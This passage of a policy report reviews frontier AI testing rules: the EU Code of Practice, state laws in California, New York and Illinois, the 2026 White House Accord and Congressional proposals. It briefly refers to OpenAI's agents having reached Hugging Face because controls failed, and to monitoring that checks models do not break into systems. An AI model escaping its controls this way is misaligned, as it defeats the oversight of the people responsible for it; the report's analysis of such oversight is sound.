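The company also decides whether to release the model. Under the Code, it must not proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable, but the company sets the criteria itself and justifies them to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

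Using these powers also requires staff who can judge a technical report and run their own tests. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter praised the AI Office's early hiring but thought its AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff. They suggested that the office copy UK AISI, which has recruited leading researchers by approaching them directly and paying well above normal government salaries.

### California, New York and Illinois

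The three state laws share the same basic design, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. According to the accounting firm KPMG, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

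None of the three laws specifies which tests a model must pass. The developer describes its own methods in its framework, and the law then requires it to follow them, so the duty is only as strict as the framework.

In Illinois, a large developer's report on a new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer that used no outside evaluators could meet the last requirement by saying so. Developers can put this information in their system cards, so companies that already publish detailed ones may not have to change much.

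The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois adds one in SB 315. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the state acted despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws.

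SB 315 requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks. A developer is large if it had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly gives developers until 1 January 2028 to have a framework, so the audits start in 2028. The law prohibits financial interests between auditor and developer, and a summary of each audit must be public within 30 days.

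Another law firm, Cooley (2026), describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. This is a real improvement on what the other two states require. If a developer's framework promises an outside test before each major release, an auditor can check whether the test took place and whether the company ignored the result. But the auditor does not have to repeat the test, and could approve a company that ran a weak test exactly as promised.

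The audits could also encourage developers to make vaguer promises, because an auditor can more easily show that a developer crossed a precise threshold it had committed to than that it failed to do "appropriate" testing. Several developers had already weakened their commitments before any audits were due.

The developer chooses its own auditor and can pick another one next year, as companies could in Gujarat's failed system. A ban on financial interests can prevent the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it does not remove the pressure to please the developer in order to be hired again.

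The audits are also only yearly, and at the pace of OpenAI's last two Astra releases, a company would release almost five models between one audit and the next. An audit can therefore show whether a company has been keeping its promises, but it will seldom affect a particular release.

Congress could eventually make parts of the Illinois law unnecessary. The state must publish a list of any federal rules on audits, incident reports and reducing catastrophic risk that are at least as strict as its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer could then meet the state's requirements by following the federal ones. This partly addresses OpenAI's earlier complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

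New York may follow Illinois. In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to add third-party verification to the state's law. Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026) lists the bill's Assembly version as still in committee.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors where people could report misconduct. Neither bill would have required developers to test a model before release, but both address a gap, because a law that requires an independent audit is of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

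Unlike Illinois, the United Kingdom has one of the most capable public testers in the world, UK AISI, but no law that obliges a company to test a frontier model, publish the results or give UK AISI access to the model.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

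- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and release, including their cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and ensures that they do not break into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
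- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The Accord's first commitment covers training, an advantage over rules that focus on release. If OpenAI's controls had worked as the Accord describes, its agents would not have reached Hugging Face. But the outside assessor judges the controls and is not required to test the model directly. The Accord also gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. It does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

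The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

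Companies without a suitable auditor had four weeks to find one. That was enough time to sign a contract with a firm they already knew, but hardly enough to compare candidates and negotiate good terms on access and publication. OpenAI had a head start because it already had agreements with four embedded assessors.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check. An early start could be useful if the auditors point out gaps in the draft standards, but auditors who help write the standards may later be reluctant to criticise them.

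Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised this type of conflict in November. She objected mainly that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire a research group to spend months trying to defeat its monitoring, while the other hires a consultancy to interview managers and read policies.

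Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and independent review of their work. She also argues that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules. Her criticism is still correct, and the deadlines announced in December do not resolve it, because they set a date for hiring an auditor without defining what makes one acceptable.

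The six companies could fill part of this gap by adopting the test of independence and the requirements for expertise and security in the EU's Code, without waiting for a new law. They would still need a separate standard for auditing controls, because the Code's clause on outside evaluators covers model testing.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could settle who may do the checking by licensing verification organisations. A draft of the Great American AI Act, the bill that House Democrats rejected in June, includes federal licences for these organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

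Licensing has clear advantages over the Accord, because a government can demand expertise and independence before it grants a licence, and withdraw the licence if an organisation does careless work. But Gujarat's experience with certified auditors shows that licensing would not be enough by itself. A licensing law would work better if the licensing body also assigned the auditors, or at least prevented developers from dismissing an auditor over an unwelcome finding.

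The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it has not yet taken a position on mandatory testing before release. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for AI. He doubts Congress has enough votes to override a veto of any bill that would slow development and give companies more time to test. The public seems more supportive than Congress, as he reports that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

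Wiblin suggests giving CAISI a proper budget through bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as those that fund the government. More money would let the centre hire more testers and build more of its own tests, both of which it would need to enforce a testing law. Until Congress passes such a law, developers could still refuse to give the centre their models.
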